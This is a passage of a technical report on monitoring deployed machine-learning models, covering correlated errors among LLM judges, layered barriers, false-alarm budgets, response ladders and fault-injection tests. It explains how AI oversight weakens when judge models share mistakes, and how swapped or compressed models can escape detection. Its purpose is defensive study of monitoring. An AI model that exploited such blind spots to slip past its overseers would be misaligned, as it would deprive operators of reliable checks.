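*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. Models from the same company were more alike, and the more accurate models shared more errors with each other even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87%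 of the time.

Shared errors distort a model's judgment of other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Weaker models scored too high because the key contained some of the same mistakes. Models stronger than the one that supplied the key lost marks for correct answers where the key was wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge written answers without an answer key and found a related bias. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Models'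 mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable, so replacing a judge with a more capable model may not make the verification more independent.

Adding more judges helps little if they share their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this as the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.39,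 or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the whole panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Similarly, in the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best of them was 90.5% accurate.

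Kohli's figures probably overstate the problem for clear-cut questions. The official answers were the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions that those people disagreed on, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers. But when Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed, disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set. A panel also had about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

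### Two compressor models trained on the same records

Suppose the plant buys a second model to check the first, and each is wrong on 40 of the 1,000 daily readings. If the two disagree, a technician visits the machine. Otherwise, the plant releases the output.

With independent errors, both models would be wrong on 4% × 4% of readings, or 1.6 a day. But the vendor trained the second model on the plant's own inspection records, as the first model's developers had done. In those records, a technician had marked machines with early bearing wear as "normal". Both models learned this mistake and repeat it on the 16 readings a day that come from such machines. Each model's other 24 errors fall at random among the remaining 984 readings, and coincide on about 24 × 24 / 984 = 0.6 of them. Both models are therefore wrong on 16.6 readings a day:

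| Readings per day | Independent errors | Shared training records |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 921.6 | 936.6 |
| Models disagree | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| Both models wrong | 1.6 | 16.6 |
| Error rate when they agree | 0.17% | 1.7% |

Agreement still lowers the chance of an error from 4% to 1.7%, but that is ten times the error rate the managers would expect if they assumed independence. For machines with early bearing wear, agreement is no evidence, because both models return "normal" every time. The shared mistakes also reduce disagreements from 77 to 47, so a manager might think the models are better than they are.

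The second model adds little to what the plant could already do. Checking the 47 outputs a day on which the two models disagree catches about 23 of the first model's errors. In the earlier example of a confidence threshold, holding back the 50 least confident outputs caught 20.

Drift makes the shared training data more dangerous. Suppose the new seals cause both models, which learned from records of the old seals, to make the same mistakes on another 40 readings a day. Both are now wrong on about 57 readings a day, and the error rate among agreed outputs rises from 1.7% to 5.9%. The models still disagree on about 47 readings a day, so the technicians won't notice the change and it won't show up on a chart of the disagreement rate.

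### Choosing and testing a checker

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for the chance that two checkers are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For the two compressor models, ρ is about 0.39. A checker can therefore be better either because it makes fewer errors or because it makes different ones, and a loss in one respect can cancel a gain in the other.

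Buying the checker from another company is not enough to make verification independent. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models from five families judge whether statements were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false statement. They used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because two of the families each contributed a single, less accurate model. Without those two models, the benefit was still at most one percentage point.

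A less accurate checker can be the better choice if it uses different evidence. Suppose the plant checks the model with a fixed limit on a separate temperature sensor, which the model doesn't use. This rule is wrong on 8% of readings, twice as often as the second model, but its errors are unrelated to the first model's. The rule and the first model would both be wrong on only 3.2 readings a day, compared with 16.6 for the two models. However, technicians would have to investigate about 114 disagreements a day instead of 47. If the new seals don't affect the temperature rule, disagreements would rise to about 147 a day after the change, which would alert the plant to the concept drift.

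Labelled cases can show whether a checker is independent enough. On a challenge dataset of 200 readings, each compressor model would make about eight errors. If the errors were independent, the models would share 0.3 errors on average, and three or more shared errors would occur less than 1% of the time. With the faulty training records, they would share about three. The test works only if someone has labelled early bearing wear correctly, so the technician who made the original mistake should not label the challenge cases.

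For language models, Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require labels. Engineers give two checkers a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A checker that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. If both checkers accept both statements, they share an error. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on how often both checkers accept a false statement.

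The true figure can be much higher, because two checkers that accept the false statement and reject the true one don't contradict themselves. In three of the researchers' datasets, two models typically shared an error on between 8% and 37% of the statement pairs on which they agreed, while the test could prove only 2% to 11%. A high result is therefore a good reason to reject a pair of checkers, but a low one doesn't show that they are independent.

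## Combining the barriers and deciding what an alarm does

Two checkers that make the same mistakes are worth little more than one, so a plant gains most when its four checks miss different things. It also has to decide in advance what each alarm will trigger and who may act on it.

### What each check catches

The table compares the checks at the compressor plant. The error chart, a drift detector that uses labels, has its own row because it is much slower than a detector that uses inputs. The cross-check is the fixed limit on a separate temperature sensor.

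| Check | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift | Software or sensor fault | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detector on inputs and outputs | Usually | Usually | Only if the inputs change too | If the fault visibly alters the data | Same evening to several days |
| Error chart | If harmful | If harmful | If harmful | If harmful | About five weeks if errors double |
| Confidence threshold | Unsure errors only | Unsure errors only | Unsure errors only | Unsure errors only | Before the technician sees the output |
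| Challenge dataset | No | No | No | Yes, except in the sensors | Next night, or before an update |
| Temperature cross-check | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the change leaves the rule valid | Yes, if the two sensors share no faulty part | Seconds for one output, a day or two for a trend |
| **What can pass them all at first** | Confident errors in a small shift | Confident errors in a small shift | Confident errors that the cross-check shares | A sensor stuck at a healthy value | |

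Review by outside experts is not in the table because it does most of its work before the model goes into service.

The main gap is concept drift that produces confident errors. If the new seals cause 30 extra confident errors a day, as in the earlier threshold example, neither the input detector nor the challenge dataset will reveal the problem, and technicians will receive 40 wrong outputs a day instead of 10. The error chart will take about 35 days to raise its alarm. By then, technicians will have received about 1,400 wrong outputs, compared with 350 in an ordinary five weeks.

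The temperature rule can close much of this gap. Its disagreements with the model rise by about 33 a day, while chance moves the daily count by only about 10 in either direction. An engineer who charts that count would notice the change within a day or two, provided the new seals don't alter the temperature at which a machine needs inspection.

Some concept drift can also be anticipated. The plant ordered the seals itself, and a hospital knows when a new guideline takes effect. If technicians inspected 100 random machines per day instead of 20 after such a change, the error chart would have its 420 labels in just over four days. With the two-week label delay, the alarm would come after about 18 days instead of 35.

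### How often all the barriers fail together

Suppose three barriers miss 20%, 30% and 25% of degradations. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5%

Now suppose that one degradation in ten defeats all three barriers at once, and that the barriers fail independently on the rest:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.015 = 0.1135, or about 11%

With one degradation a year, the plant would miss one about every nine years instead of every 67. (If the three miss rates already include the shared failures, the result is 10.4%, so this detail hardly matters.)

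The shared failures also determine which improvements are worth making. Halving every barrier's miss rate would lower the total only from 11.4% to 10.2%. Halving the shared failures, from one in 10 to one in 20, would lower it to 6.4%. Adding a fourth barrier that missed a quarter of degradations but failed independently of the other three would lower it to 2.8%.

Nobody has measured how often the four drift checks fail together, but field data exist for industrial safety equipment. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They estimated the beta-factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with similar components. They suggested values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7%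 in the handbook engineers had been using.

Suppose each of two gas detectors fails on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs it. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of occasions. With the handbook's beta-factor of 7%, both fail on about 0.08%, and with the 15% that Hauge and colleagues suggest, on about 0.16%. These figures don't transfer directly to drift checks. The beta-factor is a share of one component's failures, not of all degradations, and it describes groups of similar devices, whereas a confidence threshold and a challenge dataset work differently from each other. The installations also varied widely, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. Still, the study is a reason not to assume a low beta-factor for drift checks.

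### Why process safety demands independence first

Process engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a hazard has enough safeguards. They estimate how often the initiating event happens and multiply by each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed:

accident frequency = initiating events per year × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

This calculation gave the 1.5% figure, and it is valid only if the layers fail independently. An analyst therefore has to establish independence before crediting a layer. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) calls this rule fundamental. Bridges and Dowell were among the originators of LOPA. Where layers are not independent, the paper requires a fault tree or event tree, which can represent the parts the layers share.

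They describe companies that break the rule to get a lower calculated failure probability. A shutdown system has two sensors, two valves and one logic solver, the computer that reads the sensors and closes the valves. Some analysts count it as two systems with one sensor and one valve each, and multiply their failure probabilities. This understates the risk, because neither valve closes if the logic solver fails. Similarly, if a drift detector, a confidence threshold and a second model at the compressor plant all run on one server, all three fail when the server does.

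The initiating event must not disable the layer either. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, lists this among its criteria for independence. If the initiating event is a stuck vibration sensor, any check that relies on that sensor fails this criterion.

Barriers can also depend on the same people. Bridges and colleagues allow analysts to count a work group, such as one operations shift, only once in a scenario. If the same technicians review held outputs, respond to drift alarms and carry out the random inspections, an understaffed week weakens all three.

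A layer's reliability also depends on everything that can switch it off. In several companies' studies, pressure safety valves had failure probabilities of 0.001 to 0.02. But the probability that staff had left a nearby isolation valve closed, cutting off the safety valve, was 0.01 to 0.04, even though a tag showed that it should be open. The committee behind an industry guideline therefore set the failure probability of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until a site could prove that it did better. A drift detector can be disabled in a similar way if an engineer mutes its alarms during maintenance and forgets to turn them back on.

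Analysts don't always follow these rules. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven companies' studies in detail for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Some studies handled dependencies between initiating events and protection layers inconsistently. Others split an initiating event into steps and assumed each step was independent, which may have produced unrealistically low frequencies. In a later presentation, HSE (2016) added that LOPA does not suit complex systems well, and that it is hard to show that an operator's tasks are independent of each other. Both warnings apply to a model whose barriers rely on the same data and the same staff.

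### A budget for false alarms

Adding barriers reduces missed degradations but increases false alarms. Suppose each of three barriers raises one false alarm a month, and the model has one real degradation a year, which the barriers detect. That makes 36 false alarms and one real one, so one alarm in 37 is real. (These are alarms about the model as a whole, separate from the 100 outputs a day that the threshold holds.)

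An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 36 times out of 37. If each investigation takes half a day, staff spend 18 days a year on false alarms, and by the time the real one arrives, they have good reason to expect another false one, an effect known as alarm fatigue. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that the extra mental load can lead to further mistakes, and advise plants to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones. Their guidance includes no measurements of the effect, so a manager can't use it to decide how many false alarms are too many.

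If each barrier raised only one false alarm a year, one alarm in four would be real, but the barriers would take longer to detect a real change. Another option is to act only when at least two of the three barriers raise an alarm on the same day. If false alarms are independent, two would coincide by chance about 1.2 times a year. But with the miss rates above, the share of degradations missed would rise from 1.5% to about 16%, even without common causes.

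Even that is optimistic, because the barriers work at different speeds. An input detector may raise an alarm on the first evening, while the error chart may not raise one until five weeks later. If the rule counted alarms up to seven days apart, about 17 pairs a year would occur by chance. False alarms can also share a cause, such as an unusually cold week.

The response to an alarm should match the strength of the evidence. A single alarm can trigger a low-effort response, such as extra inspections, which also show whether the alarm was real. More demanding responses can wait for a second, unrelated alarm or a confirmed rise in errors.

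### A ladder of responses

The plant has five main responses. The table gives one possible set of rules, which managers should write down before the first alarm.

| Response | Typical trigger | Who may start it | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the output | Low confidence, or disagreement with the temperature rule | Software | Technician who has checked the machine |
| Tighten the threshold | Alarm from the input detector | Software or shift supervisor | Model engineer |
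| Sample more labels | Any alarm, or a planned change to the equipment | Shift supervisor | Model engineer |
| Return to the previous model | Failed challenge dataset after an update | Engineer on call | Model engineer and independent verifier |
| Fall back to fixed inspection rounds | Error rate above that of the rounds, a faulty sensor feed, or over 150 held outputs in a day | Any technician or supervisor | Plant manager, with the verifier's approval |

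A technician who suspects a fault should be able to stop the model at any hour without first finding a manager. Restarting it should require approval from someone other than the engineers who built it, because they will be under pressure to restore it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend clear roles and written procedures for interventions. They also advise plants to negotiate contracts that let the operator, not the vendor, control when AI features are on.

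Staff should choose the response that fits the cause instead of trying the responses in order. Tightening the confidence threshold does little against confident errors and nothing against a sensor stuck at a healthy value. Returning to the previous model is the right response to a bad update, but it won't help with new seals, because the previous model was also trained on data from the old seals.

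The last response needs the fallback threshold that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend, though they do not say where to set it. The agencies also want failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI.

Whether to switch the model off depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose the fixed inspection rounds give the wrong answer for 6% of machines. If 4.4% of the model's released outputs are wrong, it exceeds the managers' limit of 4%, but switching it off would make things worse unless its errors are more dangerous. If 8% are wrong, the rounds are better. The plant should therefore measure the error rate of its rounds before the model takes over, while technicians still do them every day.

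### Choosing a response under a budget

Software can make some of these choices. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, present a controller called Drift2Act that weighs the expected benefit of each response against its cost. It works in four steps:

1. Several monitors compare recent data with reference data. They include MMD, a classifier test, and changes in confidence and calibration.
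2. From these signals, the software estimates the probability of covariate shift, concept drift, drift in one subgroup, or no drift.
3. It requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound is below the limit, here 20%, it chooses among the cheap responses. If the bound is above the limit, it hands cases to people at once and schedules a return to an earlier model or, if that isn't possible, retraining.

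To stop the software from overreacting, the researchers set a minimum of 400 steps between rollbacks and 800 between retrainings. They estimated the benefit of each response by simulating drift and measuring how far the error rate had fallen after 150 steps:

| Response | Cost | Fall in error under covariate shift (percentage points) | Under concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate confidence | 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
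| Adapt to recent unlabelled inputs | 1.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Request labels | 0.05 each | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Hand cases to people | 0.3 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Return to an earlier model | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Retrain | 12.0 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

Adapting to unlabelled inputs works well for covariate shift but poorly for concept drift, because the inputs contain no information about the new answers. Retraining helps most in both cases but costs 40 times as much as handing cases to people. The six points for an earlier model under concept drift are surprising. Perhaps the current model had since adapted badly.

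The researchers tested the controller on tissue images from a series of hospitals, with labels arriving 50 steps late:

| Method | Total cost | Steps above the error limit | Steps to recover | Steps with an unnecessary response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 5% |
| Confidence threshold only | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 14% |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 21% |
| Adapting at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 82% |
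| Drift2Act without the label check | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 16% |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 10% |

Drift2Act detected the drift after 20 steps and the alarms-only method after 22, so nearly all of Drift2Act's reported advantage came from its response to the drift. The pattern was similar on pictures in different styles and on artificially altered photographs. Doubling the label delay to 100 steps lengthened the recovery from 62 steps to 78, and cutting the label budget from 3,000 to 1,000 lengthened it to 86.

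However, the numbers are inconsistent. Lamaakal and colleagues define the recovery time as the number of steps until the error rate returns below the limit, so a stream that takes 62 steps to recover must spend at least 62 steps above it, but the table reports none. Adapting at every step has a cost of one unit per step, yet the total for a stream of well over 200 steps is 58.

The label check has a similar problem. The controller samples at most 64 labels at a time, and for a sample that size the published formula adds a safety margin of 30 percentage points to the observed error rate. Even if none of the 64 outputs were wrong, the bound would be 30%, above the 20% limit, so the controller would never let the model run normally. With an observed error rate of 10%, it would need about 850 labels to get below the limit. The experiments may have used a different formula or larger samples. Until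 someone resolves these contradictions, the results are weak evidence that the controller works as well as reported.

Drift2Act's structure is still useful. A plant can list its responses with their costs, check a random sample of labels before trusting a recovery, and set a minimum time between retrainings. But it would need a tighter bound, because with this formula it would take about 6,600 labels, or 11 months of inspections, to show that the true error rate is below 8% when the observed rate is 4%. The plant would also have to add label shift and software faults, which Drift2Act does not include among its kinds of drift.

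*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tests a simpler choice between the three responses in its title. On all five simulated streams with known drift, the three-response rule retrained less often before the drift began than a two-response rule did, but it matched or beat the two-response rule's overall performance on only one. Some of the early retraining may also have been justified, because the underlying data already contained real drift. The researchers had hoped to measure the time from alert to retraining but could not, because their log recorded the number of alerts and not their times. A plant should log both the number of alerts and the time of each one.

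### The weeks before a new model is ready

Retraining doesn't protect anyone until the new model is in service. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied this delay with BGL BNP Paribas, a Luxembourg bank that uses a model to help decide whether to accept or refuse transactions. Labels typically take 10 days to arrive and quality checks on a new model take another 28, and the old model keeps making predictions in the meantime.

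The researchers built a similar model and replayed almost 1.1 million transactions from 5.6 years. They compared fixed retraining schedules with 15 drift detectors that triggered retraining, and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. The best score was 0.591 without delays and 0.587 with realistic delays. The researchers estimate that every 0.01 of MCC affects 3,000 transactions, so this difference affects more than 1,000. Ignoring the delays overstated the benefit of retraining by up to 39.86%.

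Using a detector that monitored the model's errors led to a better score with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule achieved with 136. When the budget was seven retrainings or fewer, however, a fixed schedule worked best. The ranking also depended on the delay. Of the methods that performed best at the bank's usual delay, only three kept any of their best settings both when the researchers halved the time for quality checks and when they doubled it. The detector that performs best in a test without delays may therefore not be the best one to buy.

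More frequent retraining was not always worthwhile. Retraining every 20,000 transactions instead of every 400,000 raised the score by about 0.005, while tuning the model's settings properly once at the start raised it by about 0.02. Training on the most recent 400,000 transactions also worked better than training on all available data. On a separate dataset of electricity prices, with the same 38-day delay, no retraining schedule beat keeping the original model, probably because the market had changed again by the time a new model was in service.

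If the compressor plant had the bank's 28 days of quality checks, a new model could not be in service until about 63 days after the seals changed. At 30 extra wrong outputs a day, about 1,900 would reach the technicians in that time. The plant could avoid many of the 840 that fall in the last four weeks by using the temperature rule or returning to its inspection rounds when the error chart raised its alarm. Shortening the quality checks would also help, but they are the independent review that keeps a bad new model out of service.

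### Returning the model to service

The absence of alarms is not a good enough reason to restart the model. The input detector may have stopped raising them because someone updated its reference data, and an error chart that staff have reset to zero will raise no alarm for weeks even if nothing has improved.

The engineers should first find the cause and correct it, and check whether any answers in the challenge dataset need to change. The repaired model can then run in the background while technicians continue their rounds without seeing its outputs. Meanwhile, other staff inspect 50 randomly chosen machines a day for four days. After all 200 inspections, the model passes if it was wrong on no more than 10. A model that was still wrong 8% of the time would pass only 7% of the time, while one that was back at 4% would pass 82% of the time. If a good model fails by bad luck, the plant goes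 without it for a few more weeks.

The verifier should see these results, the explanation of the cause and the alarm record before approving the restart. For the first few weeks, the plant can keep the stricter threshold and the extra inspections. It should also keep the previous model ready to load, unless that model failed.

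## Testing whether the barriers work in operation

A year without a drift alarm can mean that the model is stable or that the detector has stopped working. To find out which, engineers have to test the barriers before launch and at intervals afterwards. They can replay past degradations, plant faults, or run the barriers alongside normal work without letting them act.

### Replaying past degradations

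In a replay, engineers run the current barriers on stored data from a period when labels later showed that the model had become worse. The data must stay in time order, and each label must appear only on the day it originally arrived. If the compressor plant's replay supplied each label on the day of the reading, the error chart would seem to detect a doubling of errors in 21 days instead of 35.

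A replay tests the barriers against real degradation, with all its side effects. But a plant may have only two or three incidents on record, and only those that somebody noticed. Engineers may also have chosen the alarm limits with these incidents in mind, so they should keep at least one aside for the test. The replay should include the early stage of each incident. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, for example, would be much easier to detect at its peak, when it affected 16% of requests, than at the start, when it affected 0.8%.

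### Planting faults

Engineers can plant faults to test the barriers as often as they like, and they know exactly when each fault began and how large it was. They normally run these tests on a copy of the system so that no technician acts on a false reading.

Testers can imitate a faulty sensor by lowering every vibration value by a fifth, freezing one channel at its last value or converting pressures to the wrong unit. They should feed the altered data into the system at the same point as live data, as with challenge cases.

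They can imitate a bad update by loading last year's model. A single changed output on the challenge dataset would be enough to reveal the swap for the compressor model, but not for a language model, whose answers also change for harmless reasons. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes running Llama 3.1 8B in four ways that in theory should not affect the answers, such as on another type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers still changed, which would be three to six in a set of 200.

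Some swaps are too subtle for current methods to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), researchers replaced three language models with compressed versions that store each weight in 8 or 4 bits. None of the three detection methods they compared could reliably identify the 8-bit versions of two of the models. An undetected swap does little harm if the answers are equally good, so engineers should also record how much each planted fault raises the error rate.

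Planting faults of several sizes shows how small a change the barrier can detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) introduces a public tool for this, TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a language model. The mildest have had one step of extra training or lost about a thousandth of their weights, and the most extreme have lost all their weights.

Engineers can imitate concept drift by relabelling cases. For the new seals, they would change the right answer from "normal" to "inspect" on stored readings that those seals could not tolerate. The input detector should raise no alarm, as in Solozobov's test with reversed loan outcomes, but the error chart should raise one. Relabelling can't test the temperature cross-check, because the stored temperatures still come from machines with the old seals and the rule and the model disagree exactly as often as before. For that test,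 the plant needs readings from machines with the new seals.

A planted-fault test covers only the kinds of fault that someone has thought of. *ARGUS* (2026) reports a test of a system that monitors the health of particle detectors, using 2,720 faulty records and 80 clean ones. Fixed limits caught 33.2% of the faults and a machine-learning monitor caught 53.9%. Neither raised a false alarm, but with only 80 clean records, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7%. The fixed limits caught the faults their designers had written them for and almost nothing else. *ARGUS* warns that its results depend on the planted faults, because real detectors also fail in ways that nobody has modelled.

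### Ten planted faults at the compressor plant

Suppose the plant's engineers test the input detector by lowering all vibration values by a fifth. They run this test ten times, for 14 days each, starting on dates spread over a year. They decide in advance to count an alarm as a detection only if it comes within five days. Labelled readings show that the fault raises the number of wrong outputs that pass the confidence threshold from 10 to 40 a day. The engineers also run the detector on 90 days of data without a fault.

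The alarm comes on the first evening in five runs, on the second in three, and on the fourth and fifth evenings in the other two:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted faults caught within five days | 10 of 10 |
| Time to detection | 2 days on average, 5 at worst |
| Wrong outputs released before the alarm | 80 on average, 200 at worst |
| False alarms | 3 in 90 days, or one a month |

If the detector catches all ten faults, the plant can conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 74% of such faults, so it might still miss one in four. A detector that catches a share p of such faults has a chance of p¹⁰ of catching all ten, which is about 5% for p = 74%. To show with the same confidence that the detector catches at least 90%, the engineers would need 29 faults without a miss, or 46 with one miss. For 95%, they would need 59 without a miss.

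These numbers are valid only if the runs are separate trials. Replaying the same week ten times would give the same result ten times. Even ten different weeks with lowered vibration values would not show how the detector handles a stuck sensor.

The five-day limit matters because some alarms come by chance. With one false alarm a month, a detector that could not detect the fault would still raise an alarm within five days in about 16% of runs. With a limit of 30 days, it would appear to succeed in 64%. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the monitors that worked without labels compared 22 features at every step and raised occasional alarms even before the drift began. The alarms did not become more common as the drift grew, so an alarm during the drift was no evidence that a monitor had detected it.

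The average time to detection can also hide missed faults, because it includes only the faults that were detected. Suppose the detector had caught eight of the faults after an average of two days and missed the other two for the full 14 days. The two missed faults would have caused 1,120 wrong outputs, compared with 640 for the other eight, but would not have changed the two-day average.

The measurement should also continue until the outputs stop. If an alarm goes off on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, another 100 wrong outputs reach the technicians. Some tests should therefore be unannounced and involve the staff who would respond to a real alarm.

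Three false alarms in 90 days give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, which could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 a month. Singh could repeat each simulated 30-day cycle with new random batches, but a plant has only its own history and has to wait for more data.

### Parallel running and regular tests

Before launch, the plant can run the barriers in parallel with normal operation for three months, recording every alarm and every output they would have held back. This is the best way to measure false alarms and the reviewers' workload, because live data include night shifts, maintenance and other conditions that stored data may lack. But it is a poor test of detection, because the model may not degrade during the trial. If it degrades once a year on average, three months have only a 22% chance of including a degradation. Engineers can solve this by planting faults in the parallel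 copy. Parallel running also can't test how staff will respond once an alarm has consequences.

After launch, the tests need repeating. Process plants test safety valves at fixed intervals because a stuck valve gives no sign of trouble until someone needs it, and the same is true of a detector with muted alarms. If a barrier fails silently λ times a year and engineers test it every T years, the share of time it is out of action is approximately:

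λ · T / 2

A barrier that fails once every four years would be out of action about 12% of the time with yearly tests, but 1% with monthly ones. This assumes that the test finds every failure and that engineers repair it at once. The plant should repeat the tests after any change to the model, the reference data or the alarm limits.

### How few monitoring tools have a published test

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, looked for evidence that monitoring works outside the laboratory. They reviewed 94 sources, of which 37 were academic publications and 57 were "gray" literature, such as preprints, blogs and the websites of monitoring tools. Of these, 78 present an approach or a tool:

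| Evidence offered | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Test on a public dataset | 11 |
| Test on a private dataset | 11 |
| User study | 2 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Industry teams carried out six of the nine live evaluations, and academic teams carried out the other three. The systems tested include AlerTiger, which monitors the health of AI models at LinkedIn, and Data Sentinel, which validates data. They also include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which protect against misuse rather than drift by blocking attempts to get harmful answers from a language model.

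The review gives no separate figures for what these nine studies measured. Across all the evaluations, most measured the accuracy of models, changes in the data, or how the monitor itself ran, especially its speed. Few measured the effect on staff or on the business. Naveed and colleagues note that a detection rate is direct evidence about a monitor, while an improvement in the model after an alarm is only indirect evidence. Fewer than nine live studies may therefore have measured how many degradations a monitor caught. Only two of the 94 sources involve monitoring for concept drift, and the review cites both as examples of tests on stored datasets.

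The evidence is thinnest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 are gray literature and 33 are tool websites. The vendor Superwise reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs, and another vendor, Coralogix, reports that it has more than 4,000 teams as users. These figures measure how much the tools are used, but not how many faults they caught or missed.

The count of 45 may overstate the problem, because 42 of those sources are gray literature, mainly tool websites, and vendors may have run tests that they didn't publish there. The review also excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, which left out much of the academic research on drift detectors. Still, a buyer who finds no published test should ask the vendor for one. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitors with planted faults or past incidents before deployment. They also want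 studies to report the detection delay, the share of alarms that are real, and whether the response solved the problem.

### A simulated monitoring service for chest X-rays

Hospitals often monitor AI through informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) cite an interview study, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, for this point. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, they tested an automatic alternative in which each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the platform, ran two commercial AI tools on 1,462 stored chest X-rays at two large institutions in Britain's National Health Service. FAMOS then monitored the images, the tools' findings and how often human readers agreed with the tools, all without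 confirmed diagnoses.

At the first site, FAMOS flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual. Most had a real peculiarity, such as poor positioning or a medical implant. But the researchers had set the limit slightly above the 90th percentile of the images' own scores, so the software would have flagged a little under 10% of almost any collection. The result shows that FAMOS can pick out odd images but doesn't show whether it can detect a change over time.

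For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, CUSUM charts tested whether the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved, after adjusting for the patient's age and sex. Four charts raised an alarm, although neither vendor had updated its model during the study. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two tools had reported 20 findings between them, with two charts per finding, about two of the 40 charts would have raised an alarm by chance. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alarms may be due to chance.

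Four readers at each site then judged 180 X-rays each, in ten sessions over three months, and accepted or rejected the AI's output. At the first site, agreement with the AI stayed at about 72%. At the second, the fitted trend rose from about 70% to 83%. The readers there may have begun to rely on the AI too much, or they may have learned when to trust it. The study had no confirmed diagnoses, so we can't tell which. No reader's chart crossed its alarm limit.

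The study shows that such a service can run inside a hospital, with results on the dashboard after an average of 20 seconds. It can't show how many degradations FAMOS would catch, because the researchers planted no faults and had no confirmed diagnoses to reveal real ones. The platform also deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted the second site's data, so the results for images and findings cover only the first site. At the compressor plant, the error chart raised its alarm on day 35, by which time the same setting would have deleted the readings from the day the seals changed.

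### Monitoring programmes in daily use

Luis and colleagues cite three programmes that already monitor AI in clinical work. The one at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, covers 17 algorithms developed in-house, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe daily automatic alerts, weekly trend checks and a full yearly review of each algorithm.

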